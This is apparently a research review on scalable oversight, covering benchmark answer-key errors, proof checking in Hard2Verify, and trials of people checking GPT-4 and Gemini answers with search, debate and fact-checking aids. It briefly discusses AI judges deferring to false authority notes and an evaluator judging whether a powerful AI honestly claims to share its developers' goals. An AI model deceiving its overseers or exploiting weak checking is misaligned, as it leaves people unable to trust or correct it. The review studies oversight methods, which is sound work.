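Blind answering has two uses. If experts independently reach the answer in the key, the key is probably right. If able non-experts with web access fail to reach it, the question probably can't be answered by searching. The validator's score measures generation, or discrimination if the question lists options. It doesn't directly measure checking, because the validator never sees a supplied answer. Suppose non-experts with a search engine score 30% on two sets of open questions, one where every answer is a number that anyone can confirm by putting it into an equation, and one where every answer is a diagnosis. If the same people then saw the proposed answers, they might judge the numbers almost perfectly and the diagnoses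 little better than chance, a difference that their blind scores would not have predicted. Some studies of AI assistance nevertheless include a group with internet access only, for comparison with the assisted group.

Checking a key by reviewing it can give much weaker evidence that it is right than a matching blind answer. Suppose 75% of the keys in a set of open questions are right, and a reviewer accepts 90% of right answers and catches 30% of wrong ones. The reviewer's approval raises the chance that a key is right from 75% to only 79%. If an expert who answers blind gets 70% of the questions right, and repeats the author's mistake on 5% of the questions with a wrong key, a match with the key raises that chance to about 98%. The drawback is the number of mismatches someone would have to sort out. In nearly half of them, the key would be right and the expert wrong.

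### Reviewing Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, each with an answer and a detailed rationale. Contributors had good reasons to want their questions approved, because the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author.

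Submitted questions reached human reviewers only after several AI models had failed to answer them correctly. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*, reports that more than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 submissions that passed this test. The test also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000, though some would not pass because a model can make the same mistake as the question's author. The error rate among the questions reviewers received was therefore probably much higher than the contributors' usual error rate.

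The reviewers had a master's degree, doctorate or law degree in their field and chose submissions from their own area. Each question got one to three reviews in a first round, mainly to help authors improve their questions. Organisers and reviewers then approved the best questions for the final set. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam*, an earlier version of the same paper, that reviewers did not have to verify a rationale in full if that took more than five minutes. The instructions put the time for reviewing a whole question at three to five minutes. Reviewers mostly judged whether a question followed the guidelines.

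The *Nature* abstract describes the solutions as "easily verifiable", which could mislead an outsider. The organisers could easily check whether a model's answer matched the key, and used another AI model to do it. But five minutes was often too short to check whether the key itself was right.

The organisers later recruited students from leading American universities to solve samples of the questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. After two rounds and many corrections, the organisers estimated the rate of expert disagreement for the public set at 15.4%. Each round sampled 200 questions according to the *Nature* paper, and 300 according to the earlier version. With 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

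An outside audit found a higher rate in chemistry and biology. In 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for scientific research, used human review and AI analysis to compare the answers in those subjects with the published literature. About 29% were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In response, the organisers reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count.

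Much of the gap between 18% and 29% thus depends on how many experts check an answer and what counts as an error. The organisers describe cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question. Their two figures also imply that at least 7 of every 82 answers the panel upheld had drawn an objection from one of its experts. Experts who check alone therefore reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones.

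The organisers add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can rarely confirm from the literature. This is a fair defence of the answers, but it also means the rationale is not enough to check them. If the only evidence for an answer is what its author saw in a laboratory, a second specialist has to take it on trust, as a layperson would.

These audits don't show that experts can't catch errors when they have the rationale. The reviewers had little time and a different main task, and nobody published how many wrong keys they rejected, which can't be calculated from the final error rate alone. If the reviewers accepted 90% of right answers and the 15.4% are errors that remained after their review, the share of wrong keys they caught depends on how many keys were wrong when they arrived. They caught about 62% of the wrong keys if 30% of all keys arrived wrong,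 but only about 20% if 17% did.

The audits show that a quick approval can be unreliable even when the reader is qualified and has a written rationale. Non-experts with the same five minutes would presumably do no better. These records don't show how non-experts would do with an hour and a search engine.

### What it costs to mark every step

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. Three AI models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) wrote proofs divided into steps, and the researchers kept 200 of these proofs, with 1,860 steps in total. Human experts marked every step as right or wrong. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked adequate support or built on an earlier wrong step.

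The 52 markers, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, took an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and another 63 minutes to review the grading. The longest solution took up to four hours. The reported total for 200 solutions was over 500 hours, which is consistent with these averages. IMO contestants get four and a half hours for three problems, or 90 minutes each, so grading a solution took about as long as a contestant has to find one. However, few contestants solve all three problems, and the models' proofs may be longer than a student's.

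The markers also had help that a person checking an unfamiliar answer would lack. They had the competition's official solution and could use the web, mathematical software and AI models. Even so, each solution went through three rounds of review after the first grading. Hard2Verify is therefore good evidence of how much work careful checking takes experts. It does not show how accurately the markers would have checked without the official solution, or how many of the problems they could have solved.

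### AI models as solvers and as checkers

Pandit and colleagues had each of the three AI models check its own proofs. For each problem, they compared the share of steps the model got right when writing with the share it correctly judged when checking. The second share was higher on nearly all problems. They see this as reason for some optimism, since a checker may not need to be as capable as the system it checks.

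The deference baseline weakens this result. A model that accepted every step without reading it would be right about all the correct steps, so its checking rate would equal its solving rate. The finding therefore means that the models usually did better than blanket acceptance, which a checker can do while missing most errors. On the full set of steps, GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the correct ones and caught only 14% of the wrong ones. It still judged 63% of the steps correctly, compared with the 58% it would have got right by accepting them all.

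Results for whole solutions are more informative. The published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely correct. In the table, *a* and *b* are again the accuracy on correct and wrong solutions, respectively. The last column gives the share of wrong solutions in which the model identified the first wrong step when asked separately.

| Checker | *a* | *b* | Right verdicts overall | First error found |
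|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 92% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.91 | 89% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 67% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 37% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.16 | 34% | 1% |
| Accepting everything | 1 | 0 | 21% | 0% |
| Rejecting everything | 0 | 1 | 79% | – |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, or about 6%, but gave the right verdict on 67% of all solutions. Rejecting every solution would have scored 79%. The average of *a* and *b* is a fairer measure, because accepting or rejecting every solution scores 50% on it. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 78%, so it could tell right solutions from wrong ones much better than it could produce right ones, which supports the idea that checking is easier. But it found the first error in only about a quarter of the wrong solutions, so many of its correct rejections probably rested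 on something other than the actual mistake.

Checkers lower in the table still accept right solutions but no longer reject wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern across the general-purpose models they tested. The models' ranking roughly matched how well they solve hard problems, and the researchers suggest that checking may require some solving ability. This is the paper's least encouraging result for laypeople, who are by definition poor at solving the questions they check.

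The mistakes the checking model missed are also familiar. In one proof, the author model established a claim at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. In another, it divided the problem into cases and left one out. The human markers rejected both steps. The missing case resembles the missing exception for merchants in the tool dealer's contract.

When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of one open model, gpt-oss-120B, from low to high, its score for judging steps rose from 61 to 75 on a scale that penalises neglect of either kind of error. Taking the majority of up to 16 quick judgments from a smaller model barely helped. If people are similar, a benchmark builder with fifteen minutes of an expert's time per question should use it for one careful review rather than three hurried ones. This is only a guess, because several people differ in what they know, while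 repeated runs of one model do not. For example, a second person helped more than extra time would have when only one reviewer remembered the decades-old paper.

### Recognising a fact without being able to state it

Many expert questions, unlike proofs, have no steps for a checker to work through and depend on a fact that one either knows or doesn't. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied this case by training eight open AI models on paraphrases of invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and testing them at intervals. In one test, the models had to name the cure. In others, they had to say whether a named substance, sometimes the right one and sometimes a wrong one, was the cure.

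The models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to state the facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models switched to stating the new answer but often still accepted the old one. Such a model can give the current answer to an open question but can't help someone choose between that answer and an outdated one.

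Commercial models showed a similar gap on real facts. GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013. When it judged proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, an average of 84%. The first section's correction for guessing reduces this to 68%, which leaves checking 18 points ahead of answering, about half the raw lead of 34 points.

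The difficulty of checking an answer also depends on how close the wrong answers are to the truth. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song had held a given place in the American singles chart in a particular week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. Real experts and AI systems tend to make mistakes that are close to the truth, so a study whose wrong answers are further off will make checking look easier than it is.

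More reasoning clearly helped models check proofs, but it did not close the gap between stating and verifying facts. This makes sense because thinking longer can expose a bad inference but can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a basketball score. Extra reasoning even made the GPT-5.4 models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

### From models to people

People also find it easier to pick a name from a list than to remember it unprompted, and Davidson and colleagues connect their results to this psychological distinction between recognition and recall. A doctor who has forgotten the name of a drug, or a student who has half learned it, may recognise it at once. But this advantage requires some earlier exposure to the fact. In the commercial models, Davidson and colleagues found three stages as the coverage of a topic in the available data increased. With too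 little coverage, the models could neither state nor verify the facts. With more, they could verify but not yet state them, and with plenty they could do both. A layperson with a question about surgery is usually at the first stage, having had no earlier exposure to the answer.

Web search can change this, but the three models in Hard2Verify wrote their proofs without it, and Davidson and colleagues tested no system that looks facts up. They point out that such a system would still have to judge which retrieved answer is right. A person has the same problem, although a supplied answer can at least give them a name to search for.

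Hard2Verify also compares two abilities of one system, which was trained heavily on mathematics and judges the kind of work it can produce itself. The corresponding human experiment would compare mathematicians who solve problems with mathematicians who mark solutions. A non-expert is more like a weak model reading a strong model's proof, and the weak models accepted nearly everything. People may be more suspicious, especially if they know that many of the answers are wrong, but suspicion alone would not help them find the mistake.

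## A trial of the same questions with and without an AI answer

An experiment can measure whether people accept wrong answers as readily as weak AI models do. The larger of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues comes closest to comparing checking with answering unaided. They gave people the same 48 questions, either with an answer and rationale from GPT-4 or with only a search engine, and asked them to research each question for about 20 minutes.

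### Participants, questions and procedure

The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork, an online marketplace for contract work, choosing people who had already done a short version of the task carefully and on time. At least one later handed the work to someone else, which the rules allowed. Nearly half of those who stated their education had a postgraduate degree. Not all were strictly non-experts. About one in seven had worked or trained in medicine and one in eleven in law, but this experience had no measurable effect on the results.

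There were 12 two-option questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. The law and surgery questions came from a bar-exam guide and a surgery textbook. The researchers reworded them and added irrelevant details until a Google search for the text no longer found the original, and experts confirmed that each question still had a clear answer. One Lojban expert wrote the translation questions and another checked them. GPT-4 was right on nine of the 12 questions in each subject, so the deference baseline was 75%. Participants knew only that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

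For each question, participants set a slider to show how likely they thought each option was, once before reading GPT-4's answer, once after reading it and once after searching the web. They recorded their screens while they searched and were not allowed to use AI tools such as ChatGPT. The researchers counted a response as correct if the participant gave the right option more than 50%, and as half correct at exactly 50%.

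GPT-4 chose which option to defend, so this trial used open consultancy. Nobody had trained it to convince these readers. Some researchers think a demanding test should include such training, and a model trained that way might have misled people more often.

A random half of the participants also received six prioritized research guidelines, which were questions GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The other half saw only the answer and rationale. The researchers separately recruited ten people who worked through the trial questions with web search and no AI answer.

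### A Lojban question, step by step

One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in one word, which was *klaku* in option A and *krixa* in option B.

GPT-4 split the English sentence into parts and chose option A. According to its rationale, both translations begin with the same words for "at the funeral, I", but option A then means "can only cry" and option B "can only scream". The argument therefore depends entirely on the meanings of two words. Of the six guidelines for this question, the two that GPT-4 marked as high priority were to look up those words. The other four concerned the shared grammar, possible alternative translations and idiom.

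In one participant's screen recording of such a search, the person typed both words into Google together. The results included a Lojban dictionary entry that defines *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling and refers the reader to *klaku*. They also included a Wiktionary page listing the words from other languages used to build *klaku*, including the English "cry". This supports GPT-4's answer, although someone who stopped at "cries out" could easily have chosen the wrong option. The recording continues for another 220 logged steps of browsing and reading.

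GPT-4 evidently answered this question correctly. The paper lists how many high-priority guidelines accompanied each of the three Lojban questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Each had at least three, while this question had two.

The rationale saved the reader little work here. Because the two options differ by one word, someone with no supplied answer could have seen what to look up and run the same search. A rationale would help more with a question about surgery, where a reader may not know which of a dozen symptoms matters, but it could also do more harm by drawing attention to the wrong one.

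### Similar averages from very different scores

| How people worked | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with GPT-4's answer | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Search, with GPT-4's answer and guidelines | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Search only (ten people) | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Accepting every answer | 0.75 | 0 |

On average, people who were given GPT-4's answer did no better than people who only searched. Both groups did about as well as they would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer, but no better. The 106 participants spent roughly 1,700 hours on research, at 20 minutes a question.

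The scores of the people who saw only the answer and rationale had a standard deviation of 0.04. If each person's chance of getting each question right had been an independent 74%, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.06. The smaller spread suggests that they tended to get the same questions right and wrong, as they would if most of them usually accepted GPT-4's answers.

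The ten searchers' scores varied much more. Two scored 0.896 and 0.875, higher than all 106 people who had seen an AI answer, and two scored only 0.500 and 0.583, lower than 98% of those people. The other six averaged about 0.74. If the ten had been a random sample from the same population, working in the same way, they would have had the two best scores out of 116 only about once in 150 trials. That calculation is suggestive at most, because it tests a pattern noticed in the same results.

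The two high scores show that a search could expose many of GPT-4's errors. The top scorer's 0.896 is 43 correct answers out of 48. Even if that person got all 36 of the questions that GPT-4 answered correctly, they must also have got at least seven of the 12 that it answered wrongly. The runner-up must have got at least six. People who saw only the answer and rationale averaged 0.74, which means that if they accepted 90% of the right answers, they caught 26% of the wrong ones, and if they accepted 95%, they caught 11%.

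A supplied answer might therefore narrow the range of results, helping people who search badly and holding back those who search well. The trial can't establish this, because the researchers added the searchers outside the randomised experiment, and the two groups may have differed in ability or motivation from the start. There were also only ten searchers. The 95% interval for their average runs from roughly 0.64 to 0.82, so the true effect of adding GPT-4's answer could be a gain or a loss of about eight points.

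Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with a larger search-only group. The version of the paper that Recchia and colleagues presented at AAAI, an AI conference, in January 2026 omits the ten searchers, who were the only people to answer the questions without an AI. The omission is defensible for a paper about oversight methods.

The two-option format also matters, because the searchers only had to pick out the right answer, not produce it. They would probably have done worse on open questions, while the checkers would still have had a specific answer to investigate. But the format also helped the checkers, since rejecting one option automatically gave them the right answer, whereas someone who correctly rejects a diagnosis on an open question still has to find the right one. The near tie in this trial is therefore weak evidence about which group would do better without options.

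The model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, was also already old when the paper came out. A current model would presumably get many more of these questions right, so accepting its answers would easily beat unaided searching, unless people have become much better at searching. The trial can't settle whether people could catch the few remaining errors, because it had only 12 wrong answers, all from an old model.

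Two equally accurate sources can be useful together if their errors are independent. Suppose a searcher who is right 73% of the time finishes before seeing the answers of an AI that is right 75% of the time. They would agree on about 62% of two-option questions and be right on 89% of those. On the remaining 38%, each would be right about half the time, so those questions should go to an expert. In practice, the errors would overlap because some questions are hard for everyone. But a person who reads the AI's answer before searching may lose much of this information, because their agreement with it is no longer independent.

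### Why the research guidelines did not help

The guidelines were supposed to direct people to weak points in GPT-4's reasoning, but they produced no overall gain in accuracy. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those who received guidelines were slightly less accurate than those who did not (0.72 against 0.74). This difference disappeared among the 39 people in the second wave.

For each of GPT-4's 12 wrong answers, Recchia and colleagues asked an expert which guidelines would probably lead a non-expert towards the truth. The experts approved 39% of the guidelines, and 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. They approved ten of 18 in surgery but only four of 18 in Lojban. Every question had at least one useful guideline, but the reader couldn't know which ones were useful, and following all six in 20 minutes left little time for each.

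GPT-4 was poor at pointing out its own mistakes. This is unsurprising, because a model that could identify the fact missing from a rationale might not have made the error. A different model, or one with web access, might write better guidelines.

The guidelines seem to have harmed people's performance on questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly. People who received them became more doubtful but no better at finding errors. They moved just as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as everyone else, but less far towards its right ones.

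The researchers also tried to teach an AI the methods of the two best searchers. They trained GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 72 of the pair's recorded searches and had it write imaginary searches for 362 new questions. Its answers were no better than when the researchers simply asked it the questions. This is a weak test of the methods, though, because an imaginary search can't give the model new information.

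### Confidence rose even when GPT-4 was wrong

Participants read GPT-4's answer and then searched. On average, they were more confident in the answer after searching than before, whether it was right or wrong.

Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of an option divided by the probability of its alternative. A 50% belief has log-odds of 0, a 75% belief about 1.1 and a 90% belief about 2.2. Let *R* be the average movement towards GPT-4's answer, from the first slider to the last, when it was right, and *W* the movement when it was wrong. For people without guidelines, the average log-odds of the correct answer rose by 1.17, so

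0.75*R* − 0.25*W* = 1.17

In the researchers' statistical model, *R* − *W* is about 0.72. Solving the two equations gives *R* ≈ 1.98 and *W* ≈ 1.26. A person who began at 50% and moved by these amounts would finish 88% sure of GPT-4's answer when it was right and 78% sure when it was wrong. These figures are rough because they combine raw averages with a model's estimate. The same calculation for people with guidelines gives 85% and 78%.

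The ten-point gap is evidence that participants could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, since they moved less towards the wrong ones. But someone who reports being 78% sure of a wrong answer has still accepted it, and a scheme that records only whether they accepted it loses the information in their lower confidence. An overseer that collected probabilities from many people might be able to pick out doubtful answers even when the majority accepted them.

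In their written explanations, participants often said they became more confident because they found nothing that contradicted GPT-4. One person with a surgery or medical question found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. Another, answering a question on evidence law, found several exceptions that would make hearsay admissible and no reason to prefer the other option. A third, who didn't understand the legal material well enough to decide, wrote "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", because AI is usually right in that person's view.

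Some of this is reasonable. Suppose a search finds a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and mistakenly finds one for 5% of right answers. A person who is 75% sure beforehand that an answer is right, and finds no contradiction, should then be about 83% sure, even if the answer is wrong. But for the 40% of wrong answers where they find a contradiction, their confidence should fall to about 27%. Averaged over all the wrong answers, their log-odds should fall by about 0.56.

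More generally, someone who updates by Bayes's rule and correctly judges the strength of their evidence will not move towards wrong answers on average, measured in log-odds. The participants did move towards wrong answers, so they probably overestimated the strength of the evidence from a failed search. Alternatively, some people may have trusted GPT-4's answer too little when they first read it and corrected for this by the end, regardless of what they found online.

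Recchia and colleagues call the effect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that confirming any part of an answer made participants more confident in all of it. The explanations fit this account, but the trial does not rule out another cause, since misleading web pages could push people towards the same wrong option even without seeing GPT-4's answer. Separating the two would require comparing the searchers' confidence on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong with everyone else's, but the researchers report only the searchers' overall accuracy.

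In the second wave, the researchers added a bonus of $15 for each correct answer to the basic $17.50 per question, but confidence in wrong answers still rose during research. The bonus gave people less reason to research carefully than it might seem, since accepting every GPT-4 answer would have earned about three-quarters of the maximum. The researchers also dropped a first-wave requirement that people who finished early spend their remaining minutes verifying claims in GPT-4's answer. That could easily have inflated their confidence, because a wrong rationale can contain many true claims. Because confidence still rose without this requirement, it can't explain the effect.

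Everyone in this trial had to search, whether or not an answer looked suspicious. When people can choose, they don't necessarily put more effort into checking wrong answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants got AI answers along with links and web search. When they saw no indication of the AI's uncertainty, there was no significant difference in how much they checked right and wrong answers. With one kind of uncertainty display, they ran about twice as many web searches for wrong answers as for right ones.

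AI judges have a related weakness, but for a partly different reason. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges tools to verify another system's work and added a false note, attributed to an authority, about whether the work was correct. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge would otherwise have got right. Some judges stopped at the first sign that supported the note, as some of the freelancers may have done. But in most of the harmful reversals by two Claude models, the judge had checked the work and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note, so more time to search would not have helped.

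### Chatting with a model instead of searching

In the smaller of their two experiments, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss questions from similar fields with GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, without using the web. Each person got four two-option questions, one from each field, and spent a median of seven minutes on each. The model's initial answer was right on three of the four. Participants knew that the initial answer was usually right, and the instructions taught them ways to test it, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model repeated it.

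Their accuracy rose from about 0.55 before the conversation to 0.71 afterwards. This was significantly below the 0.75 that the model achieved alone, so they would have done slightly better by accepting its initial answers.

The model's initial answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each person, and people answered correctly in 72 of them. Their accuracy when the model was wrong, *b*, was 0.375, and the overall score of 0.71 implies that their accuracy when it was right, *a*, was about 0.82. Tossing a coin would have given about 96 correct answers when the model was wrong. The conversations clearly didn't make people good at catching errors, though their guesses beforehand may also have been worse than a coin toss on those questions.

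The researchers read the 72 successful conversations to see how people had reached the right answer. In 20 of them, the model gave the correct answer this time, so there was no error to catch. Another 12 succeeded by accident, including four in which people seem to have chosen the opposite of what they meant and six in which they had learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or did both. These 40 are about a fifth of the cases in which the model started out wrong.

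The researchers point out that catching contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong about something or skilled at deception. The freelancers in the larger trial could at least consult sources that GPT-4 had no influence over.

Half of the 192 participants also read model-written arguments for both options before starting the conversation. They scored 0.73, compared with 0.69 for the rest, but the overall difference was not significant. People who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate when the model's initial answer was wrong, and the researchers saw no matching loss when it was right. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

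If reading both arguments helped only on the quarter of questions where the model was wrong, it would have to produce a 16-point gain on those questions to make a four-point difference overall. But the participants who read both arguments gave less accurate final probabilities than people who had not read them. Reading both made people less sure of the model, which usually made their probabilities less accurate because the model was usually right.

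### Judges who can guess what the AI would say

The researchers showed the freelancers GPT-4's answer. Recchia and colleagues worry that something similar could happen even when nobody shows evaluators an answer, which they call implicit consultancy. If evaluators already know or can guess an AI's answer, they may lean towards it before any oversight method begins.

The main example is an evaluator who must decide whether a powerful AI system is telling the truth when it says it shares its developers' goals. The evaluator already knows what the system says, the system may have been right about nearly everything else, and the evaluator's employer may prefer a favourable verdict. A debate between two AI advisers could therefore begin after the judge has, in effect, already heard from one of them.

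Neither experiment tests this idea, because every participant in the main comparisons saw the AI's answers. A direct test would be to tell some judges only that a capable AI had answered the question, let them infer its answer, and see whether their verdicts shifted. As a more practical safeguard, the researchers propose showing judges an AI's default answer before testing any method of oversight. If the method still works, it should also work when a judge has only guessed the answer.

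In the conference version, Recchia and colleagues leave implicit consultancy to future work. They also say their failure to find a benefit applies to the simple methods they tried, and that the bias may be weaker when checking is easier, such as when the judges are experts.

A later experiment used a much stronger adviser and accounted for judges' earlier beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between two statements about little-known science and technology. In one condition, each person then questioned Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for a statement the researchers had assigned. Accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. In another condition, people read a debate between two copies of the model, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

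Nobody in that experiment could search the web, and people had no reason to think their assigned adviser was usually right, so the result doesn't replicate the trial with freelancers. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, which makes the gain from debate encouraging for anyone worried about biased judges. But those beliefs were the judges' own, while Recchia and colleagues are concerned with beliefs that people hold because they attribute them to a more capable system. An opponent's arguments may do less to change beliefs of that kind.

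## Fact-checking experiments that vary what is supplied

The freelancers who worked with GPT-4 always got its answer and rationale together, so their results can't show which of the two led them to wrong answers. Fact-checking experiments can separate these effects by giving everyone the same claims and varying what comes with them, whether source passages, an AI's explanation or only its verdict. Everyone in these experiments is checking a supplied answer, which is the claim itself, and the AI's verdict is a second opinion on it. Here *p*, *a* and *b* depend on whether that verdict is right, not on whether the claim is true.

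### Passages and explanations for the same claims

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, and the instructions discouraged web searches. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection whose contributors used Wikipedia to write claims that would fool other people. The researchers kept only claims that took at least two sentences of Wikipedia to verify. One true claim was that a single spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

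One group saw only the claim. Another also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. A third saw the claim and a short explanation, including a verdict, that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from the same paragraphs. People scored 59% with the claim alone, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They took 2.53 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.01 minutes with the explanation.

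On those averages, the explanations look like a bargain. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on 22% of the claims. When it was right, people who read its explanation scored 87%, compared with 79% for passages and 61% for the claim alone. When it was wrong, they scored 35%, while people with passages scored 54% and people with nothing scored 49%. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the explanation left people worse off than no help at all. (Each person met only four or five wrong explanations. The gap of 14 points from the group with nothing is about 1.7 standard errors, and the gap of 19 points from the group with passages about 2.2.)

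The accuracy formula gives 0.78 × 0.87 + 0.22 × 0.35, or about 76%, close to the observed 74%. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading the explanation would have scored 78%. The readers did much better than guessing, but after spending a minute on each claim they were slightly less accurate than ChatGPT.

Participants did not take longer when the explanation was wrong. Those who trusted a wrong explanation often wrote that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic. Those who rejected one most often did so because they noticed that it contradicted itself (about 41% of such cases). For example, ChatGPT called false the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It then reported that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the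 Bronx.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contained inconsistencies. However, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained any, and more capable models presumably produce fewer.

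Giving people both the passages and the explanation didn't solve the problem. Si and colleagues' fourth group had both, and evidently didn't skip the passages, since they took 2.7 minutes a claim. They scored 87% when ChatGPT was right but only 43% when it was wrong, which was 11 points below the group with passages alone, although that difference was not significant.

Someone has to choose the passages, and the selection can miss evidence. The ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. When some was missing, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%, and people with passages also did worse. It is also hard to rule something out using passages. ChatGPT listed nine Bee Gees tours and correctly rejected the claim that the band went on tour eleven times, but one person in the group with both aids accepted the claim after finding "just a couple of them" in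 the articles.

### Explanations for both sides

Si and colleagues' fifth group read two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. This removed much of the over-reliance. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims where it was right. The formula gives an overall accuracy of about 69%, slightly lower than with the ordinary explanations or the passages.

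One of the claims, that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in major-league history for wins, helps explain the loss. He ranks fifth. ChatGPT's argument against the claim gave the correct rank, but its argument for the claim repeated that he was third. Someone with only these two fluent paragraphs can't tell which rank ChatGPT made up, but could find out in seconds from the right source passage.

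The most common reason people gave for their choice, in 42% of cases, was that one side seemed stronger. In another 27%, they noticed that both sides had given the same answer. One false claim, for instance, was about the "only" verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane*, and both explanations acknowledged that there was more than one. ChatGPT could not argue for the wrong side well enough to hide the truth. A model that could argue well for any claim would remove that clue, so the 56% may not hold for better models.

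### Ten displays for the hardest sentences

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, gave crowdworkers a more realistic task and let them search the web. It used 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the truth. The crowdworkers judged the same sentences, as did another version of Gemini trained for the task. This AI rater split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected verbatim quotes, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. It repeated this 50 times for each sentence and took the most common verdict as final. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

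The crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time on average, and the AI rater 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowdworkers' majority verdict 71.3%. The researchers wanted to know whether the AI could still help people with these sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did.

They compared ten displays, each shown to a separate group of about 72 people. One group had only their own web searches. Another also saw the AI's search queries and results, and a third saw those plus the quotes the AI had selected. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning (with the evidence), its verdicts and its confidence. The last group saw two complete outputs, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Every group that saw AI material also saw warnings that it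 could be misleading.

Only the search results with quotes significantly raised accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, the quotes raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, the quotes did no harm, with accuracy at 64.0% compared with 61.5% for people working unaided. This is likely because, as Jain and colleagues point out, an AI can draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence, and a person who sees only the evidence can still draw the right one.

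When the display also included the AI's reasoning and verdicts, people scored 86% if the AI was right. Their overall score of 69.8% implies that they scored about 45% if it was wrong. Adding the confidence figure did not prevent this, even though the AI had low confidence in all of these sentences. A verdict accompanied by reasoning or a confidence figure made people do worse than they would have done alone. A verdict by itself did no significant harm, and neither did reasoning without a verdict.

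Wrong verdicts can also make people doubt true claims. In an earlier study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), people's belief in true headlines fell by 12.75% when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false.

The two opposed outputs neither helped nor hurt significantly, and their overall score, 64.9%, was the lowest of the ten. This was a poor test of the idea because the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides. The display also had twice as much text as any other, so many people may have ignored it.

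Despite their different tasks, the two studies produced similar figures.

| What people had | AI right, Si and colleagues | AI wrong, Si and colleagues | AI right, Jain and colleagues | AI wrong, Jain and colleagues |
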